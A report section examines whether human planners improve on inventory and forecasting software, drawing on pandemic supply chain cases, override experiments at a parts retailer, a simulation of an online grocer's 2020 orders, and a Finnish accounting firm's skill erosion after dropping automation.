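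Commenters on RetailWire disagreed about whether retailers should fall back on old-fashioned buying skills. The article proposed cruder methods, such as replacing whatever had sold or planning by category instead of by product. One commenter replied that manual overrides would be a return to "the dark ages" and that modern software could recognise an exceptional spike. Another thought that business knowledge mattered more than ever but that nobody could analyse every product by hand. Richard Hernandez, who was doing the work at the time, described the complicated steps he had to take to adjust a legacy warehouse system while customers called about half-filled orders.

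American grocery shops coped fairly well with the pandemic. *Has COVID-19 'broken' our food supply chain?* (2020), published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that stockouts were generally short and that shoppers could find substitutes. Safety stock along the supply chain absorbed part of the shock. Some shops limited purchases per customer, and companies reduced some product ranges to the most popular varieties, partly to simplify inventory management.

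Hardly any of this evidence shows how well a particular firm's staff performed. Schleper, Gold and colleagues (2021) observed in *Pandemic-induced knowledge gaps in operations and supply chain management* that, despite many studies, researchers knew little about how the outbreak affected specific firms. The European online grocer whose ordering rule was described at the start of this report is an exception, because researchers could measure the effects of its planners' overrides.

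### Carmakers at the back of the queue

Carmakers had the opposite problem to grocers. Their sales collapsed first, they cut their orders for semiconductors, and when sales recovered they could not buy enough. C. C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in the *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that the car market had been soft since 2018 and that the pandemic weakened it further. Carmakers and their suppliers were still reducing their demand in the third quarter of 2020, he said, but it recovered suddenly in the fourth. By then, strong demand from other customers had kept many of TSMC's production lines short of spare capacity all year.

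This looks like the bullwhip effect in a slump, when a modest fall in sales can temporarily reduce a firm's orders to zero. Wei did not explain whether planning software or managers had made the cuts. The distinction hardly matters for what followed, because either could have raised the orders again in an afternoon and the chips would still not have come.

Carmakers had little bargaining power with chipmakers. Automotive chips brought in 3% of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2020, against 51% for smartphones. TSMC called the car shortage its top priority, but it had little spare capacity. Its rival UMC was running at 100% of capacity, and UMC's co-president told investors that adding more was hard, NDTV reported in January 2021. The German economy minister wrote to the Taiwanese government to ask for help.

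New factories would not solve the problem soon either. TSMC planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, but about 80% was for the most advanced chips. Carmakers lacked older, mainstream chips that control brakes, steering and ignition, according to Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*. Wei also expected customers to protect themselves by holding more stock than usual, and for longer. That made sense for each customer, but it added to orders when the factories were already full.

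### Toyota's stock of chips

Toyota had prepared for a shortage after the earthquake of March 2011, which put supplies of more than 1,200 parts and materials at risk, by the company's estimate. Its production outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota then listed 500 priority items to secure, including semiconductors, and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on the time from order to delivery. Reuters reported this, citing two Toyota engineers and two people at companies in the chip business, all unnamed.

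Like the safety stock formula, Toyota's rule called for more stock when delivery took longer. But the formula estimates risk from past forecast errors, and in an ordinary decade none of those come from an earthquake. After one disaster, Toyota's managers insured against another by holding more stock than a calculation based on normal years would have justified.

Toyota paid for the stock by returning to its suppliers part of the savings from the price cuts it demands every year. Other carmakers disliked stockpiling because surplus parts reduce profit margins (Fortune, 2022), and for almost ten years they probably looked better managed than Toyota.

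In early 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis all slowed or suspended some production. Toyota raised its output for the financial year ending that March and increased its profit forecast by 54%. Its supplier Harman, which makes audio and display systems, had been short of some chips since November but had to keep at least four months' supply for Toyota. Over 2021 as a whole, Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States. A long enough shortage will still use up a stock of two to six months.

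Besides its stock, Toyota had the advantage of a database called Rescue, which maps its suppliers and their suppliers. Toyota's head of procurement said Rescue had cut the time needed to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours, according to Fortune (2021). Supply chain managers use the results to make alternative plans, so in this case the software supports human planning.

Toyota had also kept its own expertise in chips. It opened a semiconductor plant in 1989, hired engineers from the chip industry and made a point of understanding every technology in its cars, while other carmakers left much of that to suppliers. All four of Reuters' sources considered this a major reason for its success, though two of them work for Toyota and may be overstating their own department's role. Two of the four also worried that Toyota was losing this expertise because it had transferred the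 plant to its supplier Denso in 2019. The same worry would apply to a firm that hands its planning to software.

### The overstocks of 2022

Retailers that had been short of goods for two years then had too many. The American chain Target (2022) held $15.1 billion of inventory at the end of April 2022, 43% more than a year earlier, although its sales had grown by only 4%. At the rate it was selling goods, that was about 74 days' worth, up from 57.

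Brian Cornell, then Target's chief executive, told analysts that the company had expected customers to spend less on goods once government stimulus payments ran out. "We didn't anticipate the magnitude of that shift", he said, as quoted in *Target sees Q1 sales rise as earnings fall* (Redman, 2022). The surplus was largest in bulky products such as kitchen appliances, televisions and outdoor furniture. Poorly timed deliveries added to it. NBC Bay Area reports that some stock arrived too early and some too late, and garden chairs that arrive in autumn are surplus even if the summer forecast was accurate.

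In June Target announced markdowns, cancelled orders and revised its sales forecasts by category. These measures helped push second-quarter operating income down by 87% to $321 million and the operating margin down from 9.8% to 1.2%, according to Target's results. Target also cut autumn deliveries of non-essential goods by more than $1.5 billion. Inventory at the end of July was still 36% higher than a year before, partly because Target was buying more food and household goods.

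Target's accounts show that staff could change course, but not how much of the original buying came from software. In Target's *Q2 FY2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), chief growth officer Christina Hennington describes teams reforecasting the rest of the year and working out which orders to reduce, sometimes with suppliers. The teams did much of this within a single quarter, but they could not undo purchases that had already arrived.

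### Bad forecasts, bad objectives and staff who cannot take over

These failures had different causes and remedies, though people often blame them all on automation. Target and the retailer in Beal's story both had bad forecasts. The retailer needed better information, which the manufacturer happened to have. Human planners make the same mistake when they lack information, and Cornell attributed Target's surplus to what "we" had failed to anticipate.

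Most carmakers also had a bad objective, which was to hold little stock. A more skilled planner or better software with the same objective would have kept no more chips. Even a demanding availability target can miss the risk of a long shortage. A target of 95% allows a product to run out on one day in 20, but a factory can cope with scattered days far more easily than with a shortage that lasts half a year. Amazon's lean stocks had the same weakness. Whether such an objective is bad overall depends on how often disasters come, because managers who choose low stock may save more in the quiet years than they lose in the bad one.

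A firm with good information and sensible objectives may still be stuck with the orders its software produces if its staff cannot take over. There is very little evidence that this happened in 2020 and 2021. The closest is Heaven's remark that many businesses buy machine-learning systems but lack the know-how to maintain them. However, a firm with nobody who can retrain a model could still employ excellent buyers. RetailWire's appeal to old-time skills implies that those skills had become scarce, but neither the article nor the comments include any measure of how scarce.

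There is more evidence of people stepping in successfully where they had kept doing the job. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, algorithms recommend items and thousands of human stylists decide what to send to each customer. When people began working from home, sales of yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in a quarter, and the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes with less help from the software. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the company's director of data science credited the stylists with bringing its clients along. Stylists choose from stock that somebody else has bought, so their skill is related to ordering but not the same. Unlike Amazon's vendor managers by then, they had also been practising their skill every day.

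The lack of evidence that planners had lost their skill is only mildly reassuring. A firm where this had happened would have had little reason to tell a reporter, and from outside its empty shelves would have looked like any other firm's. The crisis was also an easier test than a complete software failure would have been, because planning systems kept running, stock records survived, and planners could focus on the products with the strangest numbers while the software ordered the rest.

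## Do overrides help? A parts retailer's experiment and an online grocer in 2020

Planners intervened heavily in spring 2020, and many of them probably believed that they had saved their firms from worse. They could not know, because once a planner changes an order, nobody sees how the original would have turned out. Researchers have estimated the effect of overrides in two ways. At one retailer, they compared shops that followed the buyers' overrides with shops that ignored them. At another, they used a year of past sales to simulate what would have happened if the software's orders had stood.

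### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

Car parts are hard to plan for even in ordinary times. Each model of car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car won't start won't wait for a back order. Demand for any one part is so low that stock turns over only about once a year. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an American chain that built a software tool to forecast demand for each part in each shop, using data including local car registrations, weather and product histories. The tool also flagged for removal parts that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The chain's corporate buyers could veto these removals, and they vetoed more than half.

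The company wanted to know whether buyers overrode the tool out of pride or because they knew something useful. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this with a randomized experiment. For each product in the main analysis, the tool's recommendation took effect in about 15% of shops, chosen at random, and the buyer's decision took effect in the rest. The same part could then be kept in some shops and removed from others. Simply comparing the parts buyers kept with those they let the tool remove would have been unfair, because buyers choose which removals to veto. If they mostly keep parts with good prospects, those parts will outsell the others even if the tool would have done just as well.

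The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. Overall, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on the parts the tool had flagged. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

Buyers did well with new parts because they could get information from suppliers that the software could not get. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts directly from the manufacturer. An independent retailer therefore has no sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer knows how many it is selling. In interviews, buyers said they talk to suppliers about this all the time. Their advantage would presumably fade at a firm whose buyers no longer spoke to suppliers.

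### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025) studied a spare parts chain, probably the same one, where buyers could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. The buyers' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the software alone.

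Two differences between the experiments may account for this. In the earlier trial, buyers could overrule the software's conclusion, whereas in the later one they supplied information and the software still determined how to use it. Buyers in the earlier trial could also overrule the software only to keep a part it had flagged, and someone who tends to be too optimistic about products will make more mistakes when that is the only change they can make.

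Kesavan and colleagues report that, across the experiment's 17,476 products and 24 buyers, 97% of the total benefit from overrides came from the fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. Reviewing only the top 30% would have produced about 7% more benefit than reviewing everything, because overrides on some low-margin products lost money. Buyers do not seem to have chosen products by margin, since they changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones.

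New products again stood out. Buyers' changes cut the average squared forecast error for new products by about 60% but hardly changed it for established products. The experiment included only 521 new products.

Kesavan and colleagues also show why a well-informed planner can still make forecasts worse. Every adjustment adds some noise of its own. If the forecast error is demand minus forecast, then:

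variance of error after = variance before + variance of adjustments − 2 × covariance of adjustments and errors

The covariance between adjustments and forecast errors is large when planners raise the forecasts that were too low and cut the ones that were too high. Adjustments reduce the variance of the errors only if this covariance exceeds half the variance of the adjustments. In the spare parts experiment, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the errors of 2,065, so the variance of the errors fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770.

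In the first worked example, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 60 units, so their variance is 3,600. Suppose the planner has no real information and makes adjustments with a standard deviation of 30. The adjustments add 900 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 67, and the shop needs a safety stock of 110 units instead of 99 to achieve the same availability. Adjustments of this size would need a correlation of 0.25 with the original errors to leave the variance unchanged. A planner who is right slightly more often than not may not reach that level.

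### Small tweaks and large cuts

Research on forecast adjustments in other industries helps explain which overrides pass this test. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, which were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. Meetings to review forecasts at the drug company took about 80 hours of staff time a month.

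Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain for so much work. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make big changes only when they have a good reason, because a manager may ask about them later. Many of the small changes looked like forecasters' attempts to show they were doing their job.

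Downward adjustments were also much more useful than upward ones. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, staff raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. The researchers do not recommend banning upward adjustments, because a forecaster sometimes knows about a promotion that the software has no record of.

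The retailer's results looked bad at first. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week and adjusted about 8% of them, or roughly 500 each. Their upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But they were often adding safety stock rather than estimating the most likely demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to have enough stock to cover all but the most extreme demand. A planning system that uses the order-up-to rule would then add its own safety stock on top, so the firm would pay for the same protection twice.

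Later evidence is no more favourable to overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, although the results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward ones usually helped. The study found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and more often they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. The parts buyers who telephoned their suppliers may therefore be unusual.

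### The online grocer's orders, replayed

This doesn't settle what planners should do in a crisis, when past sales are a poor guide and a person who follows the news might do better. The most direct test comes from the online grocer introduced at the start of this report. Wang and colleagues obtained daily records from one of its distribution centres for two periods. The first set covers 17 kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables from October 2018 to September 2019. The second covers 28 products for all of 2020, including raw meat, drinks and personal hygiene products as well as fruit and vegetables.

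They then rebuilt the ordering process in a simulation. Each simulated rule received the demand forecasts the grocer had made at the time and faced the sales it later recorded. When a supplier had delivered only 70% of a real order, for example, it also delivered 70% of the simulated one. The rules differed only in how they estimated the standard deviation of the forecast error, and therefore in how much safety stock they called for. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the orders that staff had actually placed:

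- The existing rule uses the forecast errors of the past 30 days and gives each day equal weight.
- Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of its previous estimate and the latest squared error, so old errors fade quickly.
- GARCH, a method common in finance, assumes that large errors come in bursts and estimates from the data how long a burst lasts.

Before the pandemic, staff mostly followed the software, placing orders close to those of the existing rule. In 2020 they ordered much more than it recommended, and the rule predicted their orders less accurately than a simple average would have.

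The extra buying did not keep products in stock. Availability would have been 10.6% higher if the grocer had followed its existing rule in 2020, and 16.2% higher with either of the faster rules. These relative increases equal 8.9 and 13.6 percentage points, which implies that products were available on about 84% of days and would have been available on about 93% with the existing rule and 98% with either faster one.

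The table shows the differences from the actual orders in 2020. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect.

| Simulated rule | Availability | Average stock, in days of sales | Daily waste, as a share of average daily sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing 30-day rule | +8.9 points (p = 0.005) | −2.3 (p = 0.02) | −1.7 points (p = 0.009) |
| Exponential smoothing | +13.6 points (p < 0.001) | −1.0 (p = 0.47) | −0.6 points (p = 0.59) |
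| GARCH | +13.6 points (p < 0.001) | −0.5 (p = 0.73) | −0.4 points (p = 0.70) |

Two statistical tests give different results for stock and waste. Wang and colleagues ran an overall test of whether the actual orders and the three rules differed at all, and found a clear difference in availability (p < 0.001) but none in stock (p = 0.67) or waste (p = 0.13). They describe the reductions in stock as not significant. However, the direct comparison between staff and the existing rule is significant for both stock and waste. The results can differ because the overall test compares averages across very different products, and the differences between products can hide a consistent effect. The direct comparison is more sensitive because it compares each product with itself.

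It also makes chance findings more likely. The researchers made 36 such comparisons over the two periods, and about two would have p-values below 0.05 even if no rule had any effect. The gain in availability from the faster rules is too strong to explain by chance, but the saving in stock under the existing rule is less certain.

The differences were smaller in the earlier period, and the overall test found none in availability or waste. Exponential smoothing would still have cut stock by about half a day's sales, and GARCH by slightly less (both p < 0.001), so there was room for improvement in ordinary trading too. Most of that improvement would have come from using a better rule, since the existing one would have cut stock by only about 0.15 days' sales (p = 0.06).

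### Why a 30-day rule falls behind

The faster rules did well in 2020 because the size of the forecast errors kept changing. In the earlier example, the product had a standard deviation of 60, a multiplier of 1.645 and a safety stock of 99. If a lockdown raises the standard deviation to 180, the shop needs a safety stock of 1.645 × 180, or about 296, to keep availability at 95%.

No rule can know this on the first morning. Each has to learn it from the errors as they come in. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that errors average zero and that every squared error equals its expected value, which was 60² = 3,600 before the jump and is 180² = 32,400 after it. After five days, the 30-day rule has 25 old errors and five new ones:

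- Variance: (25 × 3,600 + 5 × 32,400) ÷ 30 = 8,400
- Standard deviation: √8,400 ≈ 92
- Safety stock: 1.645 × 92 ≈ 151

Exponential smoothing updates the variance each day with this formula, in which w is the weight on the latest error:

new variance = (1 − w) × old variance + w × latest squared error

With a weight of 0.5, the gap between the estimate and the true variance halves every day. The gap starts at 28,800 and is 900 after five days. The estimated variance is then 31,500, which gives a standard deviation of about 177 and a safety stock of about 292.

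| Days since the jump | 30-day rule | Exponential smoothing | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 296 |
| 1 | 111 | 221 | 296 |
| 5 | 151 | 292 | 296 |
| 10 | 189 | 296 | 296 |
| 20 | 248 | 296 | 296 |
| 30 | 296 | 296 | 296 |

The 30-day rule takes a month to adjust when the standard deviation rises, and just as long when it falls. If the standard deviation drops back to 60 once the rule has adjusted to the rise, the rule still sets safety stock at 273 five days later, compared with 110 under exponential smoothing. A shop using this rule has too little stock at the start of a disruption and too much after it, which leads to waste if the stock is fresh food.

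With real errors, a weight of 0.5 makes the estimate jumpy, because half of it comes from a single day. If the latest error happened to be zero, the variance would halve and the safety stock would drop from 296 to 209 overnight, although the danger had not passed. Wang and colleagues let the software choose the weight from past data, but a constant 0.5 worked about as well. Any rule also reacts late, because with a lead time of four days, a forecast error can be fully measured only after four days.

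The two formulas differ in another way that may have mattered in 2020. The 30-day rule measures how much errors vary around their own average. If forecasts are too low by 200 units every day, the errors do not vary, so the rule's estimate of risk is zero. Exponential smoothing, as the researchers set it up, squares the whole error, so it adds stock when forecasts are persistently too low. Some of its advantage may come from making up for bad forecasts rather than from speed.

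A planner could have seen the weakness of the 30-day rule without this algebra. Staff at the grocer were right that the recommended safety stock was too low for the start of the pandemic, but they misjudged how much to add, to which products, and when.

### More stock and more empty shelves

Staff can hold more stock than the rule on average and still run out more often, because an average doesn't show when the stock was there. Suppose one shop ends each of ten days with 150 units of a product. Its average stock is 150 and it never runs out. Another shop ends three days with nothing and the other seven with 400 units. Its average is 280, nearly twice as high, but its availability is only 70%.

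People who react to shortages can easily produce the second pattern. A planner sees an empty shelf and raises the order, which takes four days to arrive. The shelf is still empty the next morning, so the planner raises the next order too. By the time the extra goods arrive, the rush may be over. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store managers' ordering, found similar bad timing in normal business. Managers constantly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not.

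The extra stock may also have been in the wrong products. In a crisis, planners have time to check only part of the range, and they will probably check the products that had problems last week. A large delivery of fresh food can also expire before it sells, leaving the shelf empty again. That would fit the higher waste under the staff's orders.

One explanation Wang and colleagues give is that people find it harder to judge a change in how uncertain demand is than a change in demand itself. A planner can see that pasta sales have doubled, but cannot directly observe the standard deviation of the forecast error. The researchers also think that planners lacked time. Colleagues were ill or in quarantine, others were dealing with emergencies, and nobody was free to explain the software or improve it. They offer this as a theory for others to test, and their data cannot show which cause mattered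 most.

### How far to trust the simulation

The most serious weakness is that the simulation treats recorded sales as demand, even though sales understate demand whenever a shelf is empty. In the earlier example of a shop in a buying rush, customers wanted 250 units on Wednesday but the shop had only 100 to sell. If a simulated rule had stocked 120 units that day, the simulation would put demand at 100, show 20 units left over and count demand as met. In reality, the shop would have been 130 units short.

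At an availability of 84%, this could affect about one day in six, and the result depends on those days. The error biases the comparison towards the simulated rules and against the staff, so the true gain in availability is probably smaller than 10.6% or 16.2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not estimate its size. The error matters less when comparing the 30-day rule with the faster ones, since all of them face the same understated demand.

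The researchers also had to infer the existing rule, because they did not have the software's own recommendations. The inferred rule matched a manager's description and fitted the orders from before the pandemic reasonably well. If the real system worked differently, part of the gap they attribute to overrides is due to the difference between the inferred rule and the real one.

Comparing the two periods is risky because the products changed. Planning for fresh vegetables is different from planning for drinks and soap, so the figures cannot show that the same planners got worse between 2019 and 2020. The comparison within 2020 does not have this problem, but it comes from 28 products at one distribution centre, chosen partly by what data the researchers could extract from the company's information system.

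The study is good evidence that this grocer's planners did not beat their software in 2020. The exact size of their losses, and how far the result applies to other firms, are much less certain.

### When people might do better

It is hard to find evidence that planners beat their ordering rules during the pandemic. The stylists at Stitch Fix seem to have helped, but nobody measured what the company's algorithms would have achieved without them. Outside retailing, volunteers and experts in a forecasting study of Germany and Poland consistently beat a combination of computer models at predicting Covid-19 cases, but not deaths. However, forecasting one national figure with days to think about it is very different from placing thousands of orders in a morning.

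Research on demand forecasting conflicts on how uncertainty affects the value of human involvement. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer goods company sold to a large Chinese online retailer. They compared software working alone with software plus people who intervened either at the main steps of a forecast or at every step. Human involvement helped most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Ordering vegetables in March 2020 also involved a short horizon and high uncertainty.

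FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of stocking decisions that found nearly the opposite. Managers' discretion was most useful when the model had little history to work from or conditions were more uncertain. But when managers overrode the model, they reduced its recommendation 7% of the time for company-owned shops and 37% of the time for independent shops, in line with the owners' preferences. Those overrides made stocking worse, because the shops often went without products that would probably have sold.

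The findings may be compatible if "uncertain" covers two situations. In the first, demand fluctuates but data keep arriving, so software can learn from each day's error faster than a person can. The second is an event that has never happened before, which leaves the software with no data to learn from yet. On the day a government announces a lockdown, even exponential smoothing still gives a safety stock of 99, while a planner who has heard the announcement can raise it at once. By the fifth day, the software has nearly as much information as the planner. If planners do have this advantage, it lasts only a few days for each shock, and a simulation that reports averages for a whole year would hardly show it.

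### Algorithm aversion

People who override good recommendations may be showing algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey use the term to mean that people often fail to use algorithms after learning that they are imperfect, even though evidence-based algorithms consistently outperform human forecasters. A planner who makes a bad forecast tends to try again, but may give up on software that makes a similar mistake.

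Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* describes an experiment in which people saw identical forecasts with different labels. They made larger changes to a forecast when they believed an algorithm had produced it than when they believed a human expert had. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI, and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly.

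This habit is awkward during a disruption, when every forecast is bad, including the planner's own. Wang and colleagues conclude that the grocer's staff showed algorithm aversion in 2020. They measure it by how far orders departed from the rule, which is reasonable but doesn't show why the staff departed from it. A planner may override a recommendation because they distrust the software, because they have information it lacks, or because a manager has told them to avoid empty shelves whatever the cost. The parts buyers who kept new products had talked to the supplier, so it isn't useful to call them averse to algorithms.

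People can also avoid an algorithm without realizing it. Fildes and Goodwin followed a drug company for 15 years. Its managers believed they were making extensive use of a forecasting system whose main selling point was its advanced statistics, but they obtained most forecasts by overriding it, often with worse results. This went on for years before the company adopted new software and changed its process.

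Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Letting planners make small tweaks wastes some time and does little for accuracy, but this finding suggests it may make them more willing to accept the rest of the recommendation.

### What a firm loses by removing overrides

This research gives firms good reason to restrict overrides. Lokad, which sells planning software, calls them a "tax" on attention, time and money, and argues that the few people who understand a supply chain should not spend their days making small adjustments to forecasts. Lokad gains if customers agree, but the evidence mostly supports its view for established products in normal times. Amazon had reached a similar conclusion by 2015.

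Overrides also give people practice. Fildes and Goodwin note that managers may fear losing their skills if forecasting becomes fully automatic. They cite De Baets and Harvey's suggestion that people who adjust forecasts get feedback on their judgement and market knowledge, which they would miss if they accepted the software's figure. People can still learn from an adjustment that makes a forecast slightly worse. None of the experiments counted this learning as a benefit, because they measured profit or accuracy over a limited period, with the software running throughout.

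Keeping only the profitable overrides would not preserve much practice either. The 24 buyers in the later spare parts experiment looked after about 730 products each. If the chain had limited reviews to the fifth of products that produced nearly all the benefit, and kept the same number per buyer, it would have needed five buyers. They would stay skilled at judging the parts that earn the chain the most, but if the software failed, each would have to manage about 3,500 products, most of which they had never handled. Buyers also negotiate with suppliers, so a real firm would probably keep more than five, but it would still have an incentive to cut buyers.

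Some methods use planners' knowledge without allowing overrides. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tests one called Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm learns how to weight human judgement against the model's predictions. It was more accurate than ordinary adjustments. Planners who work this way still estimate demand, which is a large part of the skill they would need in an emergency, but they get no practice at turning an estimate into an order.

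A firm could keep that practice by giving planners real control over a small, changing sample of products. The parts retailer's trial shows that a company can divide decisions between people and software for a year and measure the difference. If human control cost 5.77% of profit, as it did there, and the sample were 5% of the range, the firm would give up about 0.3% of its profit, plus the planners' wages. In return, it would have people who still placed orders and a current measure of how well they did it. In a year when the software works, planners would mostly lose money by that measure, and a manager who judged them on it would be tempted to end the arrangement.

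## How skill loss stayed hidden until a firm switched off its software

A firm that stops paying for its planners to practise will not notice any loss of skill while the software works. One of the few detailed accounts of what can follow comes from accounting, not from a supply chain. Researchers interviewed staff after their employer had withdrawn the software, when they had to do by hand what they had not done for years. The researchers call the problem skill erosion, the loss of an ability through disuse.

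### A tax report at the push of a button

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied AccComp, their name for a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants keep other companies' books. Part of their job is fixed-asset accounting, which means recording what a client's buildings, vehicles and machines cost and writing that cost off over the years.

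This is difficult in Finland because a company can write off an asset at one speed in its accounts and at another in its tax return. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while the tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax deduction is €25,000 and the charge in the accounts is €10,000, so the accountant has to record a difference of €15,000. In the second year the deduction is €18,750 and the charge is again €10,000, which adds €8,750 to the difference. The accountant then has to carry the total of €23,750 forward correctly, and do the same for every other asset.

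AccComp had a specialised program for this. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The program calculated the write-offs, recorded the differences and filled in a copy of the tax form. If the tax office was likely to query an item, the program's report usually included the answer.

In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single new system. They wanted everyone on a standard platform and had no particular complaint about the old program. But the new system had no functions designed for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, even though no one had decided that the work should be manual.

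### Steps that nobody knew about

Before the change, the accountants asked for features in the new system. Some requests were ignored, but the accountants also struggled to say what they needed, because the old program had carried out steps they did not know existed. One was the yearly entry for the difference between accounts and tax. According to one accountant, the people planning the migration took this for a "luxury feature" and left it out.

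So nobody made the entries, and eventually the balance sheets stopped matching. The 2018 paper variously says this took several months, one year and two years. For the machine in the example, two years of missing entries would leave an error of €23,750. Clients and the tax agency began asking questions, and one client wanted to know how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the missing entries and correct the reports.

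The accountants no longer knew how to do some of the work, and they did not know that some of it needed doing. A complete list of what the program did, written before anyone switched it off, might have prevented the missing entries even if every accountant had been out of practice. The missing entries were a failure of procedures as much as of skill, and a failure of procedures is much easier to prevent than a loss of skill.

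Not everyone had lost a skill, because some had never learned it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people who had used both the old program and the new system. One accountant had done the work by hand years earlier and had forgotten parts of it. Another had started after the program was already running and had never learned to do the work by hand. A refresher course may be enough for the first accountant, but the second needs to learn the job from scratch.

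### Two years of relearning

The accountants studied the tax rules on their own. They copied the old program's report form into Excel and worked backwards from its figures to the calculations behind them. They could still open the old program to see clients' past data, so they could compare their own results with it. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals so nobody would have to work them out again. AccComp sent them on courses and bought advice from the vendor for the hardest cases. One accountant who used to do a little fixed-asset work on the side now spent most of her time on it.

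By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though they may not have fully recovered. The date comes from a later paper by much the same team. Nobody measured how fast or accurately the accountants worked before, during or after the change.

AccComp would do well on one of the four measures set out at the start of this report and badly on the others. Work resumed quickly, but some of it was wrong, and correcting it took consultants, courses and a lot of staff time. The accountants pleaded for the automation to come back, but managers initially refused, arguing that accountants ought to have this knowledge themselves. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system. The team's manager saw the episode as a healthy "return to the roots" but still expected more automation, because profit margins in outsourced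 accounting are thin. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the manager still considers such software highly beneficial and thinks that complacency caught the team off guard.

### The same firm again

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, based on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. It is almost certainly about the same firm. Both papers use the name AccComp, both date the replacement to 2015, and some quotations are nearly identical. In each paper, the follow-up interviews with two accountants and their manager lasted 55, 51 and 48 minutes. The papers differ on how long AccComp had used the program, which was over a decade in the earlier one and seven years, from 2008, in the later one. They should still count as one case.

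The researchers came across the problem by accident. They were asking AccComp's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned struggling without the old program. In the follow-up interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee brought it up, which makes it less likely that they suggested the idea.

### How reliance feeds on itself

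Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a set of feedback loops. A worker can relieve the burden of a task by becoming good at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps the same day. They compare using software to drinking coffee instead of sleeping, which works and is harmless in moderation but removes the pressure to deal with the underlying problem.

At AccComp the program almost never made a mistake, so the accountants came to assume that everything was in order. The researchers call this complacency and describe three effects. Accountants stopped following what the program was doing, and rarely used the function that explained its calculations at the press of a key. They also stopped keeping up with the tax rules. One accountant, called Amy in the paper, often tuned out during internal training because the vendor would build any new rule into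 the program anyway. Finally, they stopped checking the results. A colleague called Mary pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office, although the accountants were legally responsible for the reports.

Each of these habits had been a form of practice. As they lapsed, the task became harder to do by hand, which made the program more attractive and caused the habits to lapse further.

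Managers had no business reason to enforce training, because the time the program saved showed up as better performance while the loss of skill did not show up anywhere. As a safeguard, AccComp appointed one accountant as the "key user", who had to attend outside courses and pass on what they taught. The courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, and much of the firm's remaining expertise was lost.

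The program's explanations may have done some harm as well as good. Accountants who used them could learn how the calculations worked, but the others could more easily rely on the program without reading an explanation because they knew one was available. The same could happen with planning software that explains its recommendations, if planners are too busy to read the explanations.

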